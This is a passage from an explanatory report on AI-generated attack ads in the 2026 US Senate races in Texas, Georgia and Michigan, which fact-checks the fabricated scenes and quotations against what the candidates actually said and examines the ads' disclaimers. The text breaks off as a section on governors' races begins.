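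A border ad in the series shows Talarico rolling out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" in front of a border fence while a group of tattooed men with guns cheer. At a January debate, the real Talarico had said that the border should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door," according to PolitiFact. He added that the country could keep out people who meant harm. The group left out the lock and used AI to show him welcoming the kind of people he had said the country could keep out. Paxton's campaign had cut the same quotation short in an earlier ad.

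The singing ad caused an outcry on both the left and the right. Common Dreams reported that Taylor Lorenz, a liberal technology journalist, wanted undisclosed AI political ads made "illegal yesterday". Frank DeVito, a lawyer at the conservative Napa Legal Institute, called Talarico "awful" but said it was "not good" to generate a video of an opponent doing something he had not done. Others on the right boasted that they would win the midterms with "AI brainrot ads" aimed at baby boomers.

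The ad showed Talarico in an apron singing about hormones. It was about as recognizable a parody as the dancing Cornyn, though some critics treated it as a convincing fake. Its bigger problem was factual, because a viewer who knew that Talarico had never worn the dress could still come away thinking that he favored transition surgery for children.

### August and Labor Day: a surgeon and a football fan

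In August, another conservative group based an entire ad on that false impression. It showed an AI-generated Talarico as a doctor about to operate on a young child, though two months earlier he had said he opposed that kind of operation for minors. Raw Story's *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026) reported on the reaction on August 10.

Talarico next appeared in a minor role in an AI-generated ad that Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor, released for his own campaign over Labor Day weekend. The ad is set at college football games and mostly mocks Patrick's opponent, Vikki Goodwin, who is shown proposing a brisket tax and a "nostalgia surcharge" at a University of Texas game. The fake Talarico eats tofu at a Texas A&M game and asks why the "12th Man", the school's name for its fans, has to be so gendered.

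The tofu alludes to a Republican claim that Talarico is a vegan. He has denied it, and PolitiFact found that public evidence did not support it.

### September: "King James"

Paxton's own campaign released the most elaborate of the Talarico ads in September, timing it to the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, according to the San Antonio Current. The ad, "King James", is named after the candidate and the 1611 English translation of the Bible. It shows an AI-generated Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon and reciting his own version of scripture.

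The fake Talarico says, "In the beginning, God was nonbinary, and he wasn't a Christian." In his telling, God then creates six genders and gives the world a son who is "a radical feminist" and does not ask for anyone's worship. The fake Talarico calls himself "a Christian who hates Christianity". After a narrator says he is wrong for Texas, he adds that America is not a Christian nation. Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026), a favorable account from a conservative outlet, gives the full wording.

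Paxton appears at the end to say that he approved the message. Viewers could learn from this who sponsored the ad, but not that the footage of Talarico is synthetic. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) describes the ad without mentioning an AI disclaimer. Paxton's campaign did not reply when the magazine asked why the ad had not used real video.

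### What Talarico has said about God and gender

Three of the ad's lines come from remarks Talarico made in 2021. The Texas Tribune traced the lines about God and the number of sexes to debates in the Texas House, and The Washington Times (2026) reported on the podcast where the third originated.

| The fake Talarico | The real Talarico | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" | "God is nonbinary" | Speech on the House floor, 2021 |
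| "Let there be six genders" | There are more than two "biological sexes", and "in fact, there are six" | Committee debate, April 2021 |
| "a Christian who hates Christianity" | The same phrase | *Activist Theology* podcast, March 2021 |

The first line is close to a real quotation, but the ad reverses how Talarico used the Bible. He was citing Genesis to argue against a bill that would have made public school students play on sports teams matching their biological sex. He said the book's opening lines use a masculine Hebrew noun for divinity and a feminine one for spirit. In a passage quoted by Blaze Media, he also pointed to the verse in which God speaks in the plural, "Let us make human beings in our image." He concluded that God was "both masculine and feminine and everything in between" and that trans children were made in God's image.

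Talarico later said he had meant the phrase to be "provocative" and his point was that God is beyond gender. He also cited the Apostle Paul's statement that in Christ "there is neither male nor female."

Many Christians reject Talarico's reading of scripture. In Blaze Media's *‘Satan knows the Bible’*, the conservative commentator Allie Beth Stuckey agreed that God is not male or female in the way people are. But she called Talarico's statement inaccurate because God consistently refers to himself in masculine terms, such as father and king. Both of them were interpreting scripture, but Paxton's ad shows Talarico scribbling on it with a crayon, which makes a disputed interpretation look like contempt for the Bible.

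The campaign altered the second line more. In the committee debate, Talarico asked the sports bill's author how the bill would treat intersex children, who are born without typical sex traits. He listed variations in sex chromosomes and said sex was a spectrum and could be "very ambiguous". The ad replaces "biological sexes" with "genders", a word that in this argument usually refers to a person's identity, and has God create all six by command.

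Many people use "sex" and "gender" interchangeably, and Talarico did choose the number six, but Paxton knew the original wording. After winning the runoff in May, he attacked Talarico for thinking "there's actually six biological sexes." His campaign's script made the statement easier to ridicule by changing it from a claim about chromosomes to one about identity.

The third line is authentic and comes from podcast audio that the Republican National Committee's research arm circulated in June. The ad leaves out Talarico's explanation that he kept returning to the faith because he found the teachings of Jesus more radical than any political or economic philosophy. Without that explanation, he sounds like an impostor rather than a religious man complaining about organized religion.

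The origins of the remaining lines are less clear. The statement about a Christian nation fits Talarico's opposition to Christian nationalism. Citizens for Sanity's street preacher had already called Jesus a "radical feminist" in June. Neither the Tribune's collection of quotations nor The Advocate's article gives an original for that phrase, or for the line that Jesus never asked people to worship him. In *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, a fact check for FactCheck.org, Gore (2026) found that the fake repeats several things the real Talarico said about religion and gender identity, some without their context. So these lines may also have a basis in his remarks.

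Talarico's usual preaching sounds different from the monologue. In a sermon he posted on TikTok in December 2025, he said, "You can't love God and abuse the immigrant," and said the same of bullying outcasts and oppressing the poor, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The sermon is still political, and conservative voters could object to it on its merits.

### Do the texts support the defense?

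Pat Gray, a host on Blaze Media's television service, defended Paxton's ad. "Those are all things that James Talarico has actually said," he told viewers, then added, "Just not right after each other." The NRSC had made the same argument about its March ad.

The defense works reasonably well for the March ad, which showed Talarico's real posts on screen, so a viewer who disliked the performance could still read what he had written. It doesn't cover the invented commentary, which the NRSC never defended.

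It does not work for "King James". Talarico did not say that God created six genders. The order of the lines matters more than Gray acknowledged, because the campaign joined a floor speech, a committee question and a podcast remark into a statement of belief that Talarico had never made. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* also found that the ad had altered some of his wording. The headline of Blaze Media's article refers to "James Talarico's own words", but the article itself describes the speech as a "fictional monologue".

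Critics objected that viewers cannot tell which words are quoted and which are invented. That is only partly true of the March ad, because attentive viewers can identify the quotations from the text on screen. "King James" does not mark its quotations. Viewers can tell from the biblical style and the crayon that the scene is a joke, but not which of the words are real. They might believe that Talarico preaches about six genders, or assume that the campaign made up "a Christian who hates Christianity", which he did say.

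That second mistake was a risk for Paxton. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that he would probably have done better "just letting the quotes speak for themselves," since voters in both parties distrust AI.

His campaign had already tried that with an ad built from six real clips, which was about as misleading. One clip cut the podcast answer about the children at the Capitol down to "I love the trans children", and the Dallas Observer judged it the most distorted of the six. But people can check real clips against the original recordings, and the campaign did not have to write any of Talarico's lines.

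### Talarico's replies

Talarico's campaign answered most of the ads with short statements from its spokesman, JT Ennis. The statements tended to turn quickly from the video to its sponsors and did not address the quotations one by one. In March, Ennis said that Republicans were making deepfakes "to mislead Texans" while Talarico was uniting them. In September, he told the San Antonio Current that Paxton and his backers were using AI "to literally put words in James' mouth because they can't rely on facts."

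Talarico had reason to keep his response brief. *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* (Egan and Stein, 2026) uses the June ad to describe the choice targets face between replying, which draws more attention to the fake, and staying silent, which may leave some voters believing it. A point-by-point correction would also have required Talarico to explain "God is nonbinary" again, when he would rather have talked about corruption and the cost of living.

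Talarico told NBC that he had "tried in the legislature to ban AI deepfake videos in political campaigns" because they were misleading, Solender reported. He said of the ads' makers, "They are lying about a candidate in this race." He did not name a bill in the quoted remarks. In 2025 the Texas House, where he served, passed a bill requiring disclosure of AI in political ads, but it stalled in the state Senate, which is presided over by Dan Patrick, whose fake football ad came out the following year.

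Texas's 2019 deepfake law was little use to Talarico because it applies only in the last 30 days before an election and, according to FOX 26 Houston, only to state races.

By early October, candidates elsewhere were turning to lawyers. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) described a threat against Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican. Talarico's campaign seems to have made only public statements. The complaint in Texas was about trademark use in Patrick's ad. Goodwin said that Democratic colleagues had alerted the University of Texas at Austin, the trademark holder, that Patrick had used its brand without written consent.

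### The money and the result

Groups not tied to the candidates had spent more than $75 million on the primary by late February, including almost $57 million to help Cornyn, according to AdImpact figures in Newsday (2026). One pro-Cornyn group spent more than $22 million on ads against Hunt. These totals don't measure spending on AI.

In September MAGA Inc., the super PAC associated with Trump, committed $10 million to television and digital ads in Texas, split evenly between supporting Paxton and attacking Talarico. Its first two ads were about taxes, and *Trump's first major midterm money move* (Boak, 2026) reported no use of AI in them. The known spending on a single AI-generated ad in the general election, the six-figure buy in June, was much smaller.

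The race was close when Paxton's Bible ad came out. A Univision/YouGov poll that ended on September 4 showed Talarico ahead 48 percent to 43 percent among registered voters, while an Emerson College poll showed Paxton ahead by one point.

Talarico won on November 3. After one of the most expensive Senate campaigns in the country, he became the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). His victory also ended more than three decades of Republican wins in Texas statewide elections (Jackson, 2026, *Democrat James Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic upset*). The result alone cannot show whether the AI-generated ads hurt him, helped him or made no difference.

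## Georgia Senate: undisclosed scenes of Jon Ossoff in a beauty salon

In September 2026, Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans, began a series of ads with AI-generated scenes of Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, receiving beauty treatments. The ads had no AI disclaimer. Ken Paxton's campaign in Texas had rewritten James Talarico's words, while the Georgia ads showed invented events based on a real expense, the Ossoff campaign's payments to a makeup artist.

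Ossoff was seeking a second term in a state Trump had carried in 2024. His opponent, Representative Mike Collins, owned a trucking company and had Trump's endorsement. *Democrats score early win with Jon Ossoff over Mike Collins in Georgia* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Republicans at first considered the seat one of their best chances to defeat a Democratic incumbent. Senate Leadership Fund planned to spend an initial $44 million there, its largest commitment in Georgia outside runoffs. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) reported that the money would reach every media market in the state and buy airtime during University of Georgia and Atlanta Falcons football games.

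### The Collins deepfake of November 2025

Collins's campaign had released a deepfake of Ossoff ten months earlier, when Collins was one of three candidates for the Republican nomination. The federal government was shut down, and Ossoff had voted against reopening it. In November 2025, the campaign's "War Room" account posted the video on X with a message calling Chuck Schumer Ossoff's "boss", according to AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown*.

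The fake Ossoff introduces himself and says, "I just voted to keep the government shut down." He says he wouldn't know whether that hurts farmers, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." He doubts that people who receive SNAP, the federal food aid, come to his fundraisers in New York or California, "so who cares?"

The campaign animated Ossoff's official Senate portrait and gave it an AI-generated version of his voice. AJC's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025), a column by Patricia Murphy, confirmed that the campaign had scripted the words. The vote was real, but the campaign made up the contempt that the fake Ossoff expresses for farmers and people on food aid.

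The video had a small AI disclaimer, but on a phone a caption covered it until the viewer opened the video to full screen and tapped again. Murphy first heard about the video from a friend who called in disbelief that Ossoff would say such things. Nathan Price, a political scientist at the University of North Georgia, told WSB-TV that "some people are going to believe what they see." Most of the Georgia voters interviewed for CBS News' *Can you spot an AI political ad?* said they could not tell when a political ad used AI. The interviews suggest that a hidden label was a poor safeguard, although they were not a poll.

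Collins's campaign did not apologize. A spokesman said it would be "at the forefront embracing new tactics and strategies" to get past what he called lopsided media coverage. He defended using AI in general but did not explain the invented words.

Ossoff had warned a Senate hearing in 2023 that anyone could use AI to show a senator or a challenger "making statements we never made". Two Republican state representatives who had endorsed Collins, Todd Jones and Brad Thomas, had twice gotten bills to restrict deceptive campaign deepfakes through the Georgia House, but both bills died in the state Senate.

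The NRSC followed in December with an ad timed to the University of Georgia playing in a championship football game. Two lifelike AI sportscasters sat in front of an immigration detention facility and introduced "the illegals on Team Ossoff", a group of immigrants charged with or convicted of violent crimes. AJC (2025) objected that Ossoff did not want these people on his team. The ad also had a small disclaimer at the bottom of the screen.

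### The salon ads

Senate Leadership Fund released its first salon ad on social media on Friday, September 4, 2026. *Ossoff makeup ads hint of Collins’ flagging foundation* (Torpy, 2026) describes the television version, in which a burly actor sits on a forklift and complains that Ossoff spends more on hair and makeup than any other politician in Washington. He adds, "I know what you're thinking, yes, even more than the ladies." He mocks the senator as a fake and a "pretty boy", and tells him to "put down the mascara".

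Between jokes, the ad shows AI-generated pictures of Ossoff getting a manicure, a blow-dry and a facial. The group planned to air it during college football games, presumably because it expected that audience to find the pictures especially damning.

Later ads kept the same theme, and Solender reported in October that the series mocked Ossoff as someone who "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record" and "a lot to cover up." None of the ads disclosed that they used AI, and Georgia law did not require them to. Solender gave no spending figure for the series, and the $44 million was for the group's whole campaign against Ossoff.

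### The makeup payments

The attack began with the Washington Free Beacon's *Jon Ossoff Spends Thousands on ‘Makeup Services’* (2026), published in July. The conservative outlet had searched campaign filings with the Federal Election Commission and found three payments to Stephanie Ponder, an Atlanta makeup artist with credits on *The Notebook* and two *Hunger Games* films. Stiles (2026) reported a fourth payment in *Sensitive Skin*, citing the next filing, which became public after the ads had begun.

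| Payment in 2026 | Amount | Purpose given in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | $900.00 | Makeup services |
| April 27 | $1,087.33 | Makeup services |
| June 10 | $900.00 | Makeup services |
| July | $1,749 | Event production |

The first three payments add up to the $2,887 that the Free Beacon reported in July, and the fourth brings the total to $4,636. Ossoff's campaign did not answer the outlet's questions, and no one disputed the payments in the public replies to the ad that journalists quoted. The payments were tiny compared with the more than $98 million Ossoff had raised since 2021, according to figures in *Ossoff Holds Virtual Conference as New Makeup Ad Drops* (Buis, 2026).

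The forklift driver's claim that Ossoff outspent every other Washington politician is less certain. The Free Beacon compared him with other federal candidates in 2026. By July, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had spent $1,837.93 on hair and makeup and Representative Rashida Tlaib had spent $320. But campaigns write their own descriptions of what they buy, and a search for "makeup" would miss even Ossoff's payment in July. Other candidates may have paid makeup artists under equally vague descriptions, or through the firms that film their ads.

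Stiles suspected that Ossoff's campaign had changed the description to hide the expense. The campaign filed the report after the attacks began, so this is possible, but the wording alone does not prove it.

The reported entries also do not mention the hair styling, manicures or facials in the pictures, and Ponder advertises makeup for film, video, print and runway work. Two of the payments came within days of large rallies in Augusta and Atlanta, which suggests that Ponder was preparing Ossoff to appear on stage and on camera. The Free Beacon acknowledged that it was unclear exactly what the services were.

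Such preparation is routine. Tymeka McNeal Juniors, a makeup artist who worked for CNN for 14 years, told Torpy it was "a technical necessity", especially under high-definition lights. Raw Story's *MAGA Senate hopeful’s ‘desperate’ makeup stunt torched amid blistering ad war* (2026) also includes her remark. Torpy pointed out that Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wear makeup on television too. He asked Collins's campaign what foundation its candidate used, but it did not respond.

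The ad's most consequential claim is that Ossoff "voted to raise taxes by two grand", as its narrator puts it. This closely resembles a $2,100 figure that One Nation, a nonprofit affiliated with Senate Republicans, had used in an ad a month earlier. *Is this the most dishonest ad of 2026?* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) traced that figure to Ossoff's vote against Trump's 2025 tax law and called the claim false. Voting against a large bill that also cut health programs is different from voting for a tax increase, although Republicans could answer that some earlier tax cuts would have expired without the law. The salon pictures drew attention away from the difference between those votes.

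### Ossoff's demand and the sponsor's reply

Reporters asked Ossoff about the ad the day it was released, at a virtual news conference carried by C-SPAN. He called the use of deepfakes in political advertising "deeply troubling" and "a slippery slope toward the destruction of truth in political debate." He said the ad "should come down immediately" and that Collins should condemn it. According to the rough transcript in Grabien's *Sen. Ossoff on AI-Generated Deepfake of Him in Campaign Ad*, he added that Collins had used deepfakes to lie to voters, then brought up an investigation of Collins's congressional office.

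Ossoff's answer conflated two rather different fakes. Collins's campaign had made up a speech, while Senate Leadership Fund had made up pictures to illustrate a real expense. Collins could have condemned the salon ad, but he could not withdraw it because it was Senate Leadership Fund's.

Ossoff's campaign had also distorted an opponent's words without using AI. Buis, writing for the conservative Daily Signal, noted that two Ossoff ads said Collins "wants to push you off Social Security". The claim was based on a 2025 radio interview in which Collins said tax cuts would help people "get off of Social Security" and go back to work.

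Ads from the salon series were still online on October 19, more than six weeks after Ossoff's demand, when Solender's article linked to them on X and YouTube. Neither Solender nor Torpy reported that any television station had pulled the ads, although stations are allowed to refuse ads from outside groups.

Senate Leadership Fund appears to have replied with a follow-up ad, which was mocking Ossoff as vain by September 15, according to Sam J. (2026) in *He Feels Pretty! Jon Ossoff Wanted Ad About His 'Makeup Budget' GONE*, a post on the conservative site Twitchy. The post treated Ossoff's demand as a blunder that backfired. Twitchy is not neutral, but Ossoff's objection did give the group a reason to keep talking about makeup. When Torpy asked for comment, Ossoff's campaign said only that he was facing a desperate opponent.

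### Caricature or false report?

The ads can be defended as ordinary caricature. Cartoonists have always exaggerated small truths about politicians into ridiculous scenes, and few people accuse them of fabricating evidence. The man on the forklift is plainly playing a part, his lines are jokes, and Ossoff's campaign really did pay for makeup. Unlike Stacy Garrity's ad about Josh Shapiro, this one doesn't show its target confessing to anything. Even viewers who thought the images were real might conclude only that Ossoff had once had a facial, which is a minor matter.

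The case against the ads is that they look real. People are used to treating a photograph, unlike a drawing, as evidence that something happened. The salon scene is also plausible, because a politician who is often on television might well get his hair done, whereas few people would believe that John Cornyn had waltzed with Jasmine Crockett outside the Capitol. The true part of the ad makes the false part easier to believe, as Hany Farid had said of the DeSantis campaign's mix of real and fake pictures.

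Viewers who believed the salon scenes could also form a more damaging impression of Ossoff than the defense of the ad as caricature suggests. Federal law bars candidates from spending campaign money on personal expenses. Makeup for a rally is easy to justify as a campaign expense, but a manicure looks personal. Viewers who thought the scenes showed what the money bought would be wrong about how Ossoff had used his donors' contributions.

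Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave people with negative feelings even when they know an ad is synthetic. If so, a disclaimer would not have fully protected Ossoff. But a hand-drawn cartoon can leave the same feelings, so her point is not specific to realistic images.

The lack of a disclaimer is harder to defend. Paxton's campaign had labeled its ad showing Cornyn dancing as satire, and the joke still worked. Senate Leadership Fund could have done the same, or used an obvious cartoon, without changing its script. The group may have worried that a label would put off voters who dislike AI, but leaving it out made people more likely to mistake the pictures for real ones.

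### The result

Ossoff won easily on November 3. Mitchell (2026), in *U.S. Sen. Jon Ossoff cruises to reelection over Republican Mike Collins*, called the race "a walk in the park" for a senator whose seat had once looked like the most competitive in the country. Ossoff had built a sizable lead in the polls well before election day, and Republicans had moved resources out of Georgia. Collins also spent much of the campaign answering for ethics allegations and offensive posts by former aides, so it is hard to tell from the result whether the salon ads cost Ossoff any votes.

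## Michigan Senate: a disclosed ad that invented companions for Abdul El-Sayed

In Michigan's Senate race, a super PAC called Front Line Action ran an ad that showed the Democratic candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, in a fabricated family photograph and a fabricated scene of a board game. The ad disclosed its use of AI twice, in writing and aloud, whereas Senate Leadership Fund put no AI disclaimer on its pictures of Jon Ossoff in a salon.

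El-Sayed is a Muslim born in Michigan to parents who emigrated from Egypt. He had been health director of Wayne County, which includes Detroit. In August 2026 he won the Democratic nomination for an open Senate seat. His Republican opponent was Mike Rogers, a former US representative.

### The two scenes

The fake photograph shows El-Sayed with Hasan Piker, a left-wing podcaster and streamer, and four women whose niqabs leave only their eyes visible. In the other scene, El-Sayed sits with Piker and Eman Abdelhadi at a game that resembles Risk. Solender lists three of the cards: "Death to America," "Do not Celebrate Thanksgiving" and "Celebrate 9/11."

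El-Sayed, Piker and Abdelhadi are real people, and Abdelhadi is El-Sayed's half-sister. Solender doesn't name the four women, and with their faces covered they could be anyone. They don't illustrate a vote, a speech or a policy, and viewers learn only that they wear a form of Muslim dress.

The slogans on the playing cards have no identified speaker, so each could be the opinion of El-Sayed, Piker or Abdelhadi. When Ken Paxton's campaign wrote false scripture for James Talarico, viewers at least knew who was supposed to have said it. Here, a viewer could easily attribute all of the slogans to all three players. The choice of game encourages this, because players of Risk try to conquer the world.

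### El-Sayed's ties to Piker and Abdelhadi

El-Sayed chose to campaign with Piker. The Washington Free Beacon (2026) reported that Piker appeared on stage at a packed El-Sayed rally at Michigan State University on April 7, 2026, and noted that Piker had said America deserved the September 11 attacks.

The Republican National Committee published a longer list of contacts between El-Sayed and Piker. Crawford (2026) recounts in *RNC Releases Video on Hasan Piker's Chokehold On Abdul El-Sayed* that El-Sayed said during a 2025 stream with Piker that he had "watched a ton" of Piker's material and that it was "awesome" to meet him. The two spent the last full day of the primary campaign at a pool party, and Piker attended El-Sayed's primary-night event. The committee compiled the list to damage El-Sayed, but even the contacts it chose show Piker as a political ally, not a family member.

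Abdelhadi, a professor at the University of Chicago, is related to El-Sayed, but the published criticism of her concerns her own politics. In July, Anderson reported in the Free Beacon that she had called for a "stateless, communized society" (*It's All in the Family*, 2026). The Israeli news site Ynet described several of her posts in *Abdul El-Sayed’s sister praised Oct. 7, rebuked Sanders for condemning Hamas* (2026). On the day of the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023, she called Senator Bernie Sanders's condemnation of it "a disappointment". On the first anniversary, she posted a video titled "A blessing for October 7", in which she said her faith reminded her that justice was still possible, however powerful the oppressor.

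Whether voters should hold a candidate's sister against him is debatable. El-Sayed had brought his relatives into the campaign with a July ad in which his step-grandparents, Judy and Jan Johnson, praised his work as health director. Anderson used that ad to introduce the article about Abdelhadi, but the Johnsons' praise does not make El-Sayed responsible for his sister's posts. The criticism is fairer in Piker's case because El-Sayed chose to share a stage with him.

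Front Line Action could have made that criticism with pictures of the rally, which took place in front of a crowd. Instead, the AI-generated photograph made an alliance look like a family relationship and added strangers in veils. It also replaced the relatives El-Sayed had shown voters with a family he does not have.

A quick check may not expose the ad because it exaggerates real relationships. A viewer who looks up the names will learn that El-Sayed campaigned with Piker and that Abdelhadi is his half-sister. Both facts make the ad seem more reliable, although neither supports the slogans on the cards.

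### The sponsor's defense

Front Line Action defended the ad to CNN in early October. Solender quotes the group's statement that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in "documented reporting and records" about him and about people "associated with or supportive of his campaign."

The Thanksgiving card has the best support. In a 2019 Thanksgiving post that he later took down, El-Sayed described the destruction of Indigenous peoples as the foundation of the United States. He said Americans owed Indigenous communities more than thanks and called for reparations. Abdelhadi wrote in 2024 that Thanksgiving "would be a lovely holiday" if it "weren't attached to genocide", and described the appeal of sharing a meal in gratitude. Both were harsh about the holiday's history, but in the posts as Ynet reports them, neither told anyone not to celebrate. The refusal may come from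 Abdelhadi's 2016 statement that she would not celebrate Independence Day.

"Celebrate 9/11" is further from the evidence. It most likely comes from Piker's remark that America deserved the attacks. Saying that a country deserved an attack is different from celebrating it, though many people would find the remark as offensive as the card. El-Sayed had said neither, and in April he said that the attacks were not justified. Rogers still claimed that El-Sayed believed America had deserved them, but the Rogers campaign could support this only with a liberal commentator's past comments. If the card instead alludes to Abdelhadi's "blessing" video, Front Line Action substituted 9/11 for an attack that took place 22 years later.

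The reported remarks offer even less support for "Death to America", a slogan best known from rallies in Iran. After the Thanksgiving remark Ynet quoted, Abdelhadi adds, "May all the empires fall," which is hostile to American power but does not call for anyone's death. The Washington Free Beacon had also reported that El-Sayed said on a private strategy call, a day after the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that he could not make a public statement about it. Critics could reasonably ask why not, but his silence would not justify the card.

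No public statement could support the family photograph, because it depicts an event. Either El-Sayed posed with these people or he did not.

The phrase "supportive of his campaign" also makes the defense too easy to satisfy, since a Senate candidate has many supporters and cannot control what they say. Rahmanan (2026), in *Abdul El-Sayed disavowed the ad. But what about its message?*, accused a pro-El-Sayed ad of blaming Israel for the price of eggs in Michigan. The commentator Cenk Uygur had circulated the ad for an outside group, Rebellion PAC. El-Sayed's campaign disavowed any affiliation with it, though its first statement did not call the message antisemitic. By Front Line Action's standard, an attack ad could still base a fake scene about El-Sayed on Uygur's opinions.

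Front Line Action could have used El-Sayed's own controversial opinions instead of other people's. According to Rahmanan, a critic, El-Sayed has accused Israel of genocide in Gaza, called for an end to all US military aid to Israel, including defensive aid, and drawn moral comparisons between its government and Hamas. Rahmanan thought voters could debate these positions on their merits. The slogans on the three cards that Solender quotes are about hating America, and none mentions Israel.

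The defense is therefore partly right about the Thanksgiving card and the existence of the two relationships. It fails for the photograph, and for the other two cards if the ad presents them as El-Sayed's views.

### What the disclaimer left out

Front Line Action acknowledged in both written and spoken disclaimers that the ad was "created in whole or in part with the use of artificial intelligence." Michigan is one of the states that require campaigns to disclose AI in their ads, according to Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026). More than 70 percent of AI-generated ads had no such notice, according to Rogelberg.

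The ad's spoken disclosure was an improvement on the faint lettering in the NRSC's Chuck Schumer video, because people can hear a spoken notice even when they look away from the screen. Viewers who heard this one knew that AI had produced something in the ad.

Viewers could not tell from the disclosure what AI had generated, because "in whole or in part" would be equally true of an ad with one synthetic background and an ad with no real footage. They did not learn that the family photograph was fake, that Piker was not a relative, or that the slogans were not quotations from El-Sayed. A cautious viewer might reject everything, including the fact that Abdelhadi is El-Sayed's half-sister. Another might assume that AI had only illustrated a true story, which is roughly how Front Line Action defended the ad.

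Paxton's campaign used similarly vague wording in Texas. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that its "King James" ad carried this notice about 20 seconds in: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." Viewers cannot tell from this notice which of Talarico's lines were his own.

Front Line Action could have used a more useful disclaimer. Paxton's earlier ad of John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett was labeled "satire that does not represent real events." With the same words under the photograph and the game, viewers would have known that neither scene took place, but not whether El-Sayed held the opinions on the cards. The group would also have had to name the source of each slogan, and at least one seems to have no source.

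The researcher Scott Babwah Brennen told Michigan Public (2026) that voters typically don't notice disclaimers in ads. He recommended rules that apply to deceptive content whether it is made with AI, Photoshop or an actor. For example, Front Line Action could have created the same false association in the El-Sayed ad by hiring actors, printing the same cards and filming the game, and it would have had no AI to disclose.

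### Reactions

Solender's article includes responses from several targets of AI-generated ads, among them Josh Shapiro's spokesperson, but none from El-Sayed's campaign. El-Sayed did respond to broader attacks on his religion. After Trump falsely called him a "jihadist", he released an ad emphasizing his Muslim faith, according to Scripps News' *Abdul El-Sayed emphasizes Muslim faith after Trump calls him a ‘jihadist’* (2026). The ad let him describe his faith in his own words without repeating the slogans on Front Line Action's cards.

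Political Wire's *Trump’s Anti-Muslim Attacks Dominate Michigan’s Election* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Trump and other Republicans were trying to brand El-Sayed an "extremist" in the final days of the race. Some of Trump's former Muslim and Arab allies in Michigan considered the comments Islamophobic and racist, and some were losing hope in Republicans. Some of El-Sayed's supporters worried that the volume of attacks would sway undecided voters.

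Those reactions were to the campaign as a whole, but the same objection applies to the photograph in Front Line Action's ad, perhaps more strongly. The women in it do nothing extreme, so only their clothing could suggest extremism to a viewer. That weakens any defense that the niqabs stand for extremism and not for Islam in general.

Other conservative groups linked El-Sayed to Piker. The Washington Examiner's *GOP-backed PAC launches website to ‘expose’ Abdul el Sayed’s extremist positions* (2026) describes an ad by the Sentinel Action Fund, a super PAC supporting Rogers, that criticized El-Sayed for failing to disavow "anti-America comments" by people around him. The Great Lakes Conservative Fund ran a one-minute television ad about Piker in the Detroit market on the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. *New 9/11 Ad Hits Michigan Senate Race* (Wheeler, 2026) reports that the ad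 opened with scenes of ground zero.

The Sentinel Action Fund's charge was at least about El-Sayed's own conduct. Voters could look up what Piker had said and how El-Sayed had responded, and judge his response for themselves, but they had no comparable way to check the board game.

### A small purchase with national coverage

Front Line Action appears to have spent little on the ad. In its account of the video, the news site EconoTimes (2026) cites a September 14 Federal Election Commission filing that lists two independent expenditures against El-Sayed. An independent expenditure is money an outside group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign.

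| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Media | $80,000.00 |
| Media production | $12,187.50 |
| Total | $92,187.50 |

The filing gives September 12 as the date of public distribution but does not name an ad, so this is probably the match. If so, the "Celebrate 9/11" card reached the public one day after the anniversary. Production took about 13 percent of the money, far more than a voice-cloning subscription costs, but the filing does not separate AI work from writing, editing or the firm's fee.

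The total was small for the race and for AI-generated ads. The Sentinel Action Fund's digital campaign cost at least $1 million, more than ten times as much. The 220 ads in the Wesleyan count averaged about $620,000 each, although a few expensive ads could raise that average considerably.

News organizations gave the ad an audience well beyond Michigan. CNN asked Front Line Action about it, and Solender mentioned the "Death to America" card in the first sentence of a national survey of AI-generated ads. EconoTimes used the video as its example of the trend. Spain's El País illustrated its report with a still from an AI-generated video about El-Sayed, but the caption didn't name the sponsor.

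This attention only partly helped Front Line Action. Many of the readers could not vote in Michigan, and Solender told them plainly that the photograph was fabricated, which they would not have learned from the ad's disclaimer. But each article also repeated the slogans next to El-Sayed's name, without the group paying for it.

El-Sayed defeated Rogers on November 3 in what CBS News (2026) called "one of the most contentious contests" of the midterms. He became the first Muslim elected to the US Senate (Popli, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed Wins Michigan Senate Race*). Any effect of an $80,000 media purchase on the vote would be very hard to detect in a statewide result.

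## Governors' races in New York, Massachusetts and Florida: satire, invented characters and fake scenes

Front Line Action cited documents to defend its Michigan ad, while Republican candidates for governor in New York and Massachusetts defended their AI-generated ads as jokes. In Florida, supporters of another Republican made AI videos so outlandish that nobody needed to explain they were jokes. Three questions help to separate satire from deception in these ads: whether the scene is plainly impossible, whether it shows a real person, and whether the ad attributes words to that person.

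### New York: the Tooth Fairy and the "truthful" ad

Bruce Blakeman, the Republican executive of Nassau County on Long Island, challenged Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat. Newsday found that Blakeman posted at least 17 videos with apparent AI content between January 1 and July 17, 2026. The videos portrayed Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as thieves, professional movers and basketball players, among other things. Blakeman's spokesperson, Madison Spanodemos, said New Yorkers needed "a little humor" to cope with Hochul's tax and utility increases.

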